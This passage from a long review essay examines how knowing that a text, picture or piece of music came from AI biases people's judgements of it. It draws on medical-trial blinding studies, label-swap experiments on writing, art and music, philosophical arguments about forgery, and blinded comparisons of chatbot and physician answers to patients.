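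The results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. A ratio of 0.86 lies within the intervals of the original within-trial study and of Wang and colleagues, and right at the edge of MetaBLIND's. On this evidence, unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes probably exaggerate treatment effects, by an average that could be nearer 15% than 36%. The within-trial studies deserve more weight because only they come close to having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same thing.

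### What carries over to AI comparisons

The within-trial design is the best suited to comparisons of AI and human performance, and it works better on essays than on patients. A patient's condition may change before the second assessment, whereas every reader saw the same Queneau passages. With enough judges, assigning the labels at random also addresses the nurse-and-physician problem, because the groups will differ only by chance.

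A few changed verdicts can also alter the result of a comparison between AI and human performance, but the risk is smaller than in medical trials. Changing the verdicts on three patients in a hundred can transform a trial's result because the result often depends on a small difference between two small counts of failures. In a head-to-head comparison without ties, three changed verdicts in a hundred move the win rate by three percentage points. That would turn a 52% win rate into 49%, but it would only lower a 70% win rate to 67%.

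Hiding the source is often harder with AI work. A healed ulcer usually looks the same whatever healed it, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues could simply leave out trials in which the treatment was visible, such as those where ceramic material showed up on the X-ray. Talking therapies are a closer parallel, because patients may mention their treatment to the assessor. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent trials and found that 44 reported blinded assessors, of which 27 explained how they had kept them that way. Two had recorded the interviews, so that if a patient gave the treatment away, the team could mask that part and have a new assessor rate the rest. A giveaway in AI writing may run through every paragraph, which leaves nothing convenient to cut. (Some trials ask assessors to guess the treatment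 as a check, although CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, no longer recommends it.)

The direction of the bias in these trials doesn't carry over to judges of AI work. People who run a trial usually hope that the new treatment works, so their errors mostly favour it and show up in an average across trials. If judges of AI work are split between those who favour the system and those who don't, the average bias across studies could be zero even though nearly every study is biased.

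Something similar happened in trials for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, that compared a new pill with an established intravenous form of the same drug. The unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form, presumably because they trusted it more. In the study of timed outcomes, Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed these trials separately as "atypical". The ratio for these trials was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), and the 0.73 given earlier is for the standard trials only. Pooling the two sets would have moved the average towards 1 and made the assessors look more impartial than either set suggests.

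To see whether bias could be predicted, Hróbjartsson's team had two colleagues score how involved each trial's unblinded assessors were in the trial, as a rough measure of how much they wanted the treatment to succeed. The scores didn't predict the bias, though 21 trials is a small sample for finding such a pattern. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 in individual trials, and the team advised against using their average to correct other results. Evaluators of AI have even less reason to use that average, since a correction in the wrong direction would add to the error.

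## Label experiments on writing

Researchers can change the stated author of a text without changing the text itself. Since 2023, several teams have done this with poems, stories, summaries and political messages. Most found that readers rate text lower when they believe AI wrote it. Their estimates of the size of this bias differ by a factor of about five, and it's less clear whether the bias affects anything beyond the ratings.

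### A famous name and a plain label

The human label in the Queneau experiment named a famous author. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only on AI judges, whose bias stayed about the same size even when the labels were "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI".

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed plain labels to people. Their judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and the labels said only "Human Generated" or "AI Generated". The workers compared human and AI versions of three kinds of text:

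- **Rephrasing.** They chose the more readable of a Wikipedia introduction and an AI rewrite of it.
- **Summarisation.** They read a news article and chose between a human summary and an AI one.
- **Persuasion.** They chose which of two paragraphs better supported a claim, such as that social media should verify its users' identities.

The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. Each task received 1,800 judgements under each labelling condition, and each worker could join only one condition per task. The table shows the AI's win rate, with the average of the two labelled results in the last column.

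| Task | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarisation | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 52.4% |

Labels can therefore sway readers even without a famous name. Swapping plain labels moved the win rate by 32 to 37 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for the human readers of Queneau and 34.3 for the AI judges. Because those AI judges were more biased than only one group of people on one task, it is risky to conclude that AI judges are more biased than people in general.

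(The paper's own percentages need some care. It gives the gain from correctly labelling the human rephrasings as 32.9%, but that is relative to the unlabelled score. In percentage points, the gain is 16.)

These results also allow a better check of the simple model than the Queneau data did, because Zhu and colleagues asked the workers who saw no labels to guess which text was human. For rephrasing and persuasion, the guesses were at chance, so the model predicts an unlabelled win rate equal to the midpoint. Both actual rates were within about a point of it. For summarisation, workers picked out the human text 56.9% of the time, which makes pA − pH about 0.14. Multiplying this by half the swing between true and reversed labels, 18.7 points, gives 2.6 points. Subtracting that from the midpoint gives a predicted win rate of 55.3%, compared with an actual rate of 55.0%.

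That is a good fit, although sampling error alone could move each figure by a couple of points. The workers also had to guess the source before they stated a preference, which must have made them think about authorship. Their guesses and preferences were related, which is consistent with people applying the same prejudice to a guess as to a label.

It's unclear why these workers reacted so much more strongly than the readers of Queneau. They earned 42 to 60 cents for a task that typically took three or four minutes, and they may have used the label as a quick way to choose between two similar paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues rejected answers that took under 20 seconds, but a worker could spend a minute on the page and still go by the label.

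A forced choice also can't show whether the labels hurt the AI text or helped the human one, since any gain for one is a loss for the other. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), an earlier paper on persuasive content, gives the second explanation in its title. The distinction matters to psychologists, but it doesn't change how much the labels lower the AI's win rate.

### Short stories, one to a reader

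In *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had each participant read one short story, either human-written or AI-generated. Regardless of the story's true source, half the participants were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Instead of making a forced choice, they rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

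In this experiment, 1,682 people rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026), an Italian newspaper's report on the published version. Believing that a human wrote a story raised its ratings by about another 3%. The best-rated combination was therefore an AI story with a human label, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reports.

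If the 3% applies equally to both kinds of story, true labels would cut the AI's lead on quality from 6% to about 3%, and its lead on engagement from 8% to about 5%. Reversed labels would raise the leads to roughly 9% and 11%. These figures are rough because they are based on rounded percentages in a press report rather than the average for each combination of story and label.

The AI stories' lead is also less certain than the label effect because the experiment used only six stories, according to Il Foglio. (Il Foglio also reports that each participant read all six, but an earlier version of the paper describes one story per person.) Seventeen hundred readers are enough to establish quite precisely that people preferred these AI stories to these human ones, but six stories can't represent fiction in general, and a different choice of human stories might have reversed the result. The label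 effect is less affected by this problem, since each story appeared under both labels and served as its own control. Zhu and colleagues used 200 human texts for each task, so their unlabelled win rates are less likely to depend on a lucky selection.

### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, an article by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. It covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

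An earlier paper by the same team, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), found that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated short stories. Later experiments with stories from GPT-4 did find that disclosure lowered evaluations. The team suggests that the novelty of ChatGPT may have worn off, or that people may react differently to better writing, but the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

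The paper's *Online Appendix* describes each experiment. Every participant read a single text, so the contrast effect that Horton and colleagues found with paintings can't have inflated the results. ChatGPT wrote all the texts in 15 of the experiments. The human label credited "a poet" in the first experiment and usually "a participant in a prior study" in later ones, so texts labelled as AI-written were rated lower even than texts credited to an anonymous amateur.

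Most of the experiments were attempts to find conditions under which the penalty would shrink or disappear:

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person, poem or prose, emotional tone | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | No significant change |
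| Having readers first read about AI's impressive abilities | No significant change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, no significant change in two repeats |
| Saying that a person wrote the text using AI | About the same as for AI alone |

In one experiment, giving the AI human traits made the penalty worse, with a *p*-value of .006, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about six times in a thousand. Raj and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with stronger wording the second time, and did not find the effect again. With so many outcomes and conditions, a few low *p*-values will occur by chance, which is a reason to distrust any single experiment that appears to show that a particular kind of writing escapes the bias.

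Some of the individual null results are also less informative than they seem. In the first experiment, on poems, one statistical analysis showed that the AI label lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment, but another analysis of the same data showed no effect on any of them. The team explains that the first averaged the label's effect over all six poems, whereas the second measured it on one baseline type of poem and treated the others as departures from that baseline. Taken alone, the second analysis would wrongly suggest that the label made no difference.

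The final experiment tested whether readers penalised AI writing only because ChatGPT's stories were weak and readers took the label as the explanation. The researchers took five winners of a *Writer's Digest* short story competition from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI, and told some readers that an AI model was the author. This lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, as did saying that a person had written the story with an AI model's help. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a separate study in which the AI label also lowered ratings, whether a person or an AI model had written the story.

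The equal penalty for AI assistance matters for studies that compare people working alone with people using AI, because a judge who knows which work was assisted may mark it down as heavily as work written entirely by AI.

The cause of the penalty is less certain, though the team favours authenticity as the explanation. In every experiment that measured it, readers thought the AI-labelled text less authentic, and adjusting for that difference removed the label's significant effect on their ratings. But "authentic" nearly means "written by a person", so readers who rate AI-labelled text as less authentic may only be repeating the label. The researchers also didn't assign authenticity at random. In several experiments, adjusting for perceived effort or for how much readers liked the author removed the effect just as well, as one would expect if disappointed readers lower all their ratings together.

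Raj's team kept the text the same and changed only the label, so the experiments estimate *b* but not *D*. They don't show whether AI writes well, as Raj says in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

### Marks, money and opinions

A reader can call a leaflet badly written and still come round to its view, so a rating of a text doesn't show whether it changed the reader's mind about its subject. In the "persuasion" task that Zhu and colleagues used, workers rated which paragraph supported the claim better, but nobody checked whether it had convinced them. Many evaluations of AI writing collect only ratings, so it matters whether a label that lowers ratings also changes what people do.

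In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked GPT-4 for a story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. They gave all 654 participants a short biography of Brown and told them that the story was representative of his writing. They also told half of the participants that ChatGPT had written it. The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. Participants then said how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

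The researchers then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price, not their own offer, and read the ending. A low offer couldn't reduce the price, but it could lose someone an ending they would have been happy to pay for, so people had a reason to offer what the ending was worth to them.

The AI label lowered an overall index of quality by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. It had almost no effect on what participants offered for the story's ending. Offers from those who saw the label and those who didn't differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of typing, and their reading times differed by around 2%. The contrast between ratings and offers was sharpest among the 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story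 half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about as much for the ending.

The experiment shows that the label didn't lower offers as much as it lowered ratings, but it can't show that the lower ratings had no effect on offers. Across the whole sample, a participant who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings should have lowered offers by only about 1.3 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out an effect larger than 0.18 standard deviations, but 1.3 cents is smaller than that unless the offers, which could range from 0 to 50 cents, were bunched within a few cents of each other.

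The offers may also have reflected something other than the quality of the writing, since people often want to know how a mediocre story ends. The label seems to have changed how closely people read, because the share who could remember who said a particular line was 6.6 percentage points lower in the AI group.

Raj and colleagues included a similar test in one of their experiments, in which 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The AI label had no significant effect on whether they did. But in that experiment the label also didn't significantly affect the text's appeal unless the AI had a name and a picture, so there was little drop in appeal that could have affected people's choices.

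### When the label does not change the message's effect

The best evidence on persuasion itself comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The label attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

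The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. Of the people who saw a label, 92% accepted it, so the small differences weren't due to people missing or disbelieving the labels.

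An effect of 1.04 points is about a tenth of the messages' total effect, and the confidence interval extends to nearly a third. Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of 3 points. If an AI label reduced persuasion by 6.2%, as it did ratings of creative writing, the difference would be 0.6 points, and this study would most likely have missed it.

Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label. The gap between the AI and human labels grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. But this excluded 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Such uneven exclusions can bias the result, as they can in the empathy study, so the analysis that includes everyone is safer. The clearest exception to the overall result was among older participants, for whom the AI label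 reduced the message's effect by 3.13 points compared with the human label.

The labels also had no significant effect on participants' ratings of how accurate the message was or how likely they were to share it, so this experiment doesn't support the conclusion that labels change ratings but not opinions. The wording may explain this, since both labels claimed expertise, and "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI Generated". The content may also matter. These were factual messages about unfamiliar policies, with errors corrected by hand, and readers may care less about who assembled facts than about who wrote a poem. Each participant also saw only one message, whereas the workers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment saw an AI label and a human label side by side.

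The two experiments on persuasive writing therefore differ in their labels, in what they measured and in whether readers compared two texts. Any of these differences could explain why the swing was 32 points in one and close to zero in the other. An experiment that crossed plain and expert labels, and asked the same readers for both a rating and an opinion, would separate these explanations.

### Comparing the effects

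The studies use different scales, but their results can be roughly converted to standard deviations. In the first poem experiment by Raj and colleagues, the correlations between the AI label and the three ratings ranged from −0.07 to −0.09. With two groups of equal size, this means the label lowered ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the standard error of the average change in opinion implies a standard deviation of about 16 points.

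Choices between two texts need an assumption. Suppose each text gives the reader an impression equal to its quality plus the label effect plus some random noise, and the reader picks the text with the stronger impression. If the noise follows a normal curve, the size of the bias in standard deviations of that noise is

size of *b* = (*z* reversed − *z* true) / √2

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with the AI's win rate below it. For the Queneau passages, GPT-4's win rate of 61.5% under reversed labels corresponds to a *z* of 0.29 and its 47.8% under true labels to −0.06, so the bias is about 0.25.

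| Study | Measure | Reduction due to the AI label (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, first poem experiment | Ratings of one text | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Haverals and Martin, human readers | Choice between two texts | 0.25 |
| Abel and Johnson | Ratings of one text | 0.28 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choice between two texts | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Abel and Johnson | Money, typing and reading time | Under 0.05 |
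| Gallegos and colleagues | Change of opinion | 0.06 |

The noise in one reader's impressions is not quite the same measure as the spread of ratings across many readers, so small differences in the table mean little. Zhu and colleagues' result still stands out. The two lowest rows suggest that labels affect behaviour and opinions less than they affect ratings, but the margins of error for the offers and for the change of opinion both reach about 0.18, as large as the penalty in the poem experiment. It is reasonable to think that ratings overstate a label's practical effect, but too early to say that it has none.

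The size of the bias relative to the AI's lead matters for claims that AI writes better than people. In Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 poetry experiment, whose data Chen and colleagues reanalysed, *D* is about 1.07 points and *b* is about −0.81, so true labels should leave the AI poems ahead by about a quarter of a point if the bias is the same for both kinds of poem. The AI's lead in Sears and Weisberg's short stories also survives, at perhaps half its size. GPT-4's small advantage over Queneau disappears. In all three of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, an AI that was level or slightly ahead loses by a wide margin.

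These reversals happened because the unlabelled contests were so close. The AI texts came from models that are now at least two years old, and a stronger AI system could still win despite the same bias. Under the assumptions used for the table, an AI system would need to win about 57% of unlabelled choices from readers like those in the Queneau experiment to win half of their choices under true labels. With Zhu and colleagues' workers, it would need to win between 66% and 69%.

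## Label experiments on pictures and music, and the argument that origin matters

Readers in most of the writing experiments rated how good a text was. Researchers who work with pictures often also ask what a picture is worth or how much skill it took, and an AI label lowers those ratings more than it lowers how much people like the picture.

### What an AI label takes off a picture

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed 149 people 30 pictures from ArtBreeder, a website that makes images with AI. They labelled each picture "human-created" or "AI-created" at random, separately for each person. Horton and colleagues had run a similar experiment with 119 people and 28 pictures, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of those artists' styles. More than 70% of their participants said they couldn't have told the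 two kinds apart without the labels.

The table shows how much the AI label lowered each rating. The unit is the standard deviation, across participants, of the difference between a person's average scores under the two labels.

| Rating | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | not asked | 0.21 |
| Liking | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.29 | not asked |
| Colourfulness | not asked | 0.30 |
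| Skill | not asked | 0.48 |
| Profundity | 0.63 | not asked |
| Price or worth | 0.82 | 0.57 |

(Bellaiche and colleagues report smaller effects, 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth, because they measured the spread differently. The table recalculates them from the published *t* statistics so that the columns match.)

Bellaiche's team discarded a rating if the participant misreported the label. This removed only 113 of 4,470 ratings, so lopsided exclusions aren't a problem here as they were in the empathy study. A second experiment, with 148 new participants, again found the largest drop in ratings of worth.

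Some of the drop in estimated price is a reasonable inference from the label. When Horton's participants saw two paintings labelled as human-made, they guessed on average that the second had taken 36 hours to paint. When the second was labelled as AI-made, the average guess was 18 hours. People are right to expect that a program made the picture faster, and they may also be right that it would sell for less. This reasoning can't explain the lower brightness ratings, because the picture is equally bright under either label. Brightness ratings fell nearly as much as liking did, so the AI label may have made people rate everything a little lower. However, the effect on colourfulness was no longer significant when each person saw only one kind of label.

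*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that the AI label had a small negative effect on basic visual qualities such as colour (six studies) and on emotion and liking (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on meaning, which includes judgements of skill and creativity (26 studies). The results varied too much between studies for one value of *b* to describe them all. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, the bias was stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. The meta-analysis stopped searching for studies in September 2024, so its results may not describe how people react now.

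De Rooij also complained to Dolan that many experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, when artists mostly use it as a material. One of Horton's experiments did this even for a collaboration, describing a human painter's partner as a program "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord". People who had just seen a human-labelled painting rated the joint work 0.58 points less creative than that painting, while those who had just seen an AI-labelled one rated the joint work 0.46 points more creative. The joint work's rating therefore fell between the other two, whereas readers of stories penalised AI assistance about as heavily as AI authorship.

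The format of the question matters too. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 250 people rated art on a scale and 102 chose between two works. The choices showed a preference for human art that the ratings didn't reliably detect. The paper treats forced choice as the more sensitive measure, which may be right, but Horton's contrast effect suggests that showing two works side by side can also create some of the preference.

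### Music

Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2022), in *AI Composer Bias*, found that the effect of a label depended on the genre. Listeners liked classical excerpts less if they believed AI had composed them, but telling them that an electronic piece was by a person or by an AI system made no difference to how much they liked it. The researchers suggested that electronic music already sounds artificial. In an earlier experiment without labels, they had found that people were more likely to attribute electronic pieces to AI. If listeners suspect that AI composed a piece regardless of the label, the label can't change their belief much, so the simple model predicts a small effect.

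Stammer, Strauss and Knees (*Perception of AI-Generated Music*, 2025) tested the genre explanation with a much wider range of music. They used two AI systems, Suno and Stable Audio, to make 76 tracks in 15 styles from swing to doom metal, and 178 people each rated 18 of them. One group was told that AI had composed the tracks, another that they came from film soundtracks, and a third that some were by people and some by AI. Average liking on a five-point scale was 2.88 for tracks described as AI-made and 3.18 for those described as soundtracks. The gap didn't differ detectably between genres, although with about five tracks per style the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

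When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for listeners' personalities, tastes and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43) and was no longer significant. They concluded that attitudes influenced the result more than the label did. That seems too strong, because two thirds of the gap remained, and listeners had been randomly assigned to the groups, so differences in attitude shouldn't explain much of the gap. Listeners also answered the attitude questionnaire after the music, and hearing 18 tracks described as AI-made may have changed their answers.

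A bigger worry is the word "soundtrack". It implies a human composer, but it also invites people to imagine a film, which could make any music more enjoyable. The third group's ratings give this some support. These listeners were unsure about the source, with an average guess of 3.26 on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Under the model, their liking should therefore have been roughly halfway between that of the other two groups. It was 2.87, as low as for people who believed that everything was by AI. Listening for signs of a machine may make people notice faults, or the AI label may have had no effect and the soundtrack label may have raised ratings. A group with a plain "human composer" label would have settled the question.

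The choice of AI system affected ratings more than any label did. Listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points above Stable Audio's, about twice the raw difference between the AI and soundtrack groups. Both systems were 2024 versions.

Other studies of music disagree about whether there is a bias. Stammer and colleagues review experiments with string quartets and pop music that found none, and PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* reports another null result for pop. But they also describe 2023 work by Millet and colleagues, covering several art forms, which found that listeners felt less awe and heard less creativity in music they thought was by AI. Wu and Holmes (2026) studied the stories people imagine while listening. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, they used four human pieces and four by the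 composing program AIVA, and listeners engaged less with whichever pieces carried the AI label.

A good reputation only partly protects artists who are thought to have used AI. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* describes a study in which the film composer Hans Zimmer lost standing with people who believed he had used AI, although they assumed he had relied on it less.

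In a 2024 experiment by Ansani and colleagues, also in Stammer's review, participants rated identical piano performances higher when they believed a person was playing, and reported musical differences that didn't exist. David Cope blamed his first bad reviews on the stiffness of a self-playing piano. The stiffness was probably real, but the same bias could have made reviewers who knew a machine was playing hear more of it than there was.

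### The AI Art Turing Test

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, created the picture quiz that Chen and colleagues analysed. He called it the AI Art Turing Test and describes it in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* Participants guessed the sources of the fifty pictures and named their favourite.

Alexander chose the pictures to make the task hard. He rejected AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the glossy look that people associate with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. For the human pictures, he picked prestigious works but left out text, tangled wrestling poses and pop art, because AI systems handled these badly and their presence would have shown that a picture was human-made. According to his list of attributions, 26 of the fifty pictures were by AI, and two readers of the blog had made 17 of them.

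The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. People relied heavily on style. Given equal numbers of human and AI pictures in each style, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human, but only 31% of the digital art. They judged every Impressionist picture to be human except the Gauguin, the only one a human had painted.

The two most popular pictures were by AI, as were six of the top ten, and Alexander concluded that most people slightly preferred AI art. The top ten is weak evidence for that, because AI made just over half the pictures. If the source made no difference, about five of the top ten would be by AI, and six or more would be by AI about 42% of the time. Without the Impressionist pictures, only four of the top ten are by AI, and the top two are by humans. An average rating for every picture would have been more informative than a list of favourites.

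Among the 1,278 participants who said they hated AI art, the two favourite pictures were still by AI, as were half of the top ten. In their defence, Alexander suggests that they may be tired of seeing bad AI pictures in the same typical style, a style he had kept out of the quiz.

Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, found a clearer preference in a more conventional experiment. People chose between two unlabelled artworks, one by a human and one by DALL·E 2, and significantly preferred the AI's. A separate group identified the AI picture more often than chance, so a picture can be recognizable as AI-made and still be preferred.

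### Picking the best pictures

If the quality of an AI system's pictures follows a normal curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A blinded jury that sees only the best picture can judge it fairly and still learn little about the typical one.

Jason Allen won the digital art category at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture made in Midjourney, an AI image generator. Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023) reports that he had tried 624 prompts. If those had been 624 random attempts, the best would be about 3.1 standard deviations above average. The gain from real selection is smaller because the picker's taste differs from the jury's, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two would halve it. But Allen also revised his prompts as he went, which this estimate leaves out.

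When blinded judges prefer an AI picture that someone selected, the result shows that the system can produce such a picture, given a person with the patience and taste to find it. That's enough for an art director who will look through a hundred options, but not for someone who will use the first output. The result also leaves open how much of the credit belongs to the person who chose the picture.

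Human art is also selected, since painters discard canvases and museums and collectors pass over most painters. Comparing random AI output with Gauguin would therefore be unfair to the AI, and which comparison is fair depends on what the result is for. Alexander was open about his choices and warned that his quiz didn't represent AI pictures in general, many of which have obvious flaws.

### Forgeries and performances

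In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz discusses the writer Max Read's objection that the quiz measured people's reactions to jpegs without any context, which isn't the same as their reactions to art. Standing in front of a large canvas is a different experience from scrolling past a picture of it. Better reproductions or a real gallery could meet that objection. Neither would answer an older argument from philosophy, which holds that what the maker did is part of the work.

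Denis Dutton argued in his 1979 essay "Artistic Crimes" that a work's origin matters. He imagines two people listening to a recording of very difficult piano studies by Liszt. One is dazzled by the pianist's speed and control. The other then explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The sounds haven't changed, but the first listener was admiring a feat that the pianist never performed. Dutton thought that all art resembles performance in this respect. In his view, a painting results from someone solving problems with particular materials at a particular time, and a forgery is objectionable because it misrepresents what its maker achieved.

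The dazzled listener is in effect a blinded judge. If Dutton is right, such a judge can evaluate only the surface of a work, and telling her the source gives her part of what she was supposed to judge. The earlier argument for using the source was that it could point to faults the judge might have missed. Dutton's argument applies even when the work has no hidden faults.

Philosophers had long debated the same point over Han van Meegeren, who in the 1930s passed off his own painting of the supper at Emmaus as a Vermeer. Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that exposing the fraud did not make the painting any less beautiful. He thought it lacked originality, because painting in Vermeer's manner was an achievement in the seventeenth century but not in the twentieth. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that even if I can't see any difference between an original and a fake today, knowing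 that one is a fake gives me a reason to look harder, and I may learn to see the difference. Once experts had sorted van Meegeren's paintings from Vermeer's, the two became much easier to tell apart.

Something similar happened with the quiz. Alexander particularly liked an AI picture of a ruined gateway, but a friend who makes digital art thought it was one of the worst. She pointed to ornaments that didn't resemble anything and carved arches that trailed off halfway. Professional artists scored 66% on the quiz, compared with 60% for participants overall, and professional artists who hated AI art scored 68%. Untrained viewers' blinded judgments may change once they learn what to look for.

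Ordinary viewers seem to share some of Dutton's concern with origins. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. They also cite an experiment in which people preferred a wine after being told, falsely, that it was expensive. Ratings alone don't show whether a label reminded people of an achievement they have reason to value or merely suggested to them that they were enjoying themselves.

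### Looks and achievement

One reply to Dutton is that "this picture looks better" and "this picture is a greater achievement" are different claims. Lessing already makes this distinction in discussing the van Meegeren. Someone who claims only that AI pictures look good can accept everything Dutton says about performance and still want a blinded test, because knowing the source would bias judgments of how the pictures look.

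To assess a claim about achievement, by contrast, judges need to know how both works were made, including how many attempts there were, what the person contributed, and whose style the system was imitating. A one-word label is too crude, since "AI-created" covers both a first attempt and Allen's 624 prompts. Reversed labels don't work either, because a viewer who is told that a person painted an AI picture will assess a performance that never took place.

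Separating the two is harder in practice, because blinded judges still make assumptions about who made a picture. In a pilot study for Horton's experiments, people thought most of the pictures were made by humans, whatever their true source. Judges who haven't heard that AI is involved will probably imagine a painter and give the painter credit, as the listener did with the pianist. In the simple model, *D* can therefore include some of this imagined achievement. Narrower questions should reduce the problem. "Which would you rather have on your wall?" is mostly about looks, but to answer "How skilled is the artist?" a blinded judge needs information that the picture can't fully provide.

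Many claims about AI art blur the distinction between how a picture looks and what its maker achieved. Landymore, in *Egg on Face*, wrote of Alexander's quiz that AI images seem in some cases to match the old masters. That's fair as a statement about how the images look on a screen to people who aren't artists. But the quiz doesn't support it as a statement about achievement, because the AI had the old masters' work to copy and the old masters did not. Alexander remarks that people say AI can't invent new styles, but that he has never seen a human paint anything quite like one of the quiz's AI birds. Originality is an achievement, so testing his remark would mean searching the history of art for similar birds, not polling viewers who don't know where the picture came from.

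The charge that AI art is "slop" can be about how the pictures look or how they were made. If it means that the pictures are ugly, the favourites of the 1,278 people who loathed AI art count against it, at least for carefully chosen pictures. If it means that they were made without effort or thought, how they look is irrelevant. The people who were angry about Allen's prize could have agreed with the jury that his picture was the best-looking entry. They objected to what he had done to make it, which a blinded jury cannot judge.

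Buyers of much commercial work may care only about how it looks or sounds. Some of Stammer's listeners said that AI music would work well in the background while they studied or relaxed, and one said that its origin didn't matter if it sounded good. A blinded comparison suits that listener well, but it would be a poor guide for a collector who is paying partly because Basquiat painted the canvas.

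## Label experiments on medical and personal advice

Patients usually want kindness as well as medical answers, so researchers who compare chatbots with doctors often ask judges to rate the empathy of replies. Most of these researchers have hidden from the judges whether a chatbot or a doctor wrote each reply, although patients in a real clinic would often know.

### Chatbot and physician answers on a public forum

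Ayers and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in 2023, and Ruben's team later relabelled the answers from it. Ayers's team took 195 questions that physicians had answered on a public forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians who didn't know the sources preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

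The chatbot's answers were also much longer. The physicians were replying to strangers online without pay, and a short reply can seem cold even to a blinded judge.

Length probably explains some of the chatbot's lead, but not all of it. In a later study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers beat the clinicians' on empathy, but its brief answers did not do so significantly. But in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired people with a background in psychology to answer 101 posts from people seeking support. Their replies averaged 234 words. Two of the three AI models averaged 147 and 166 words, and judges rated their replies as more empathic by about 0.4 standard deviations.

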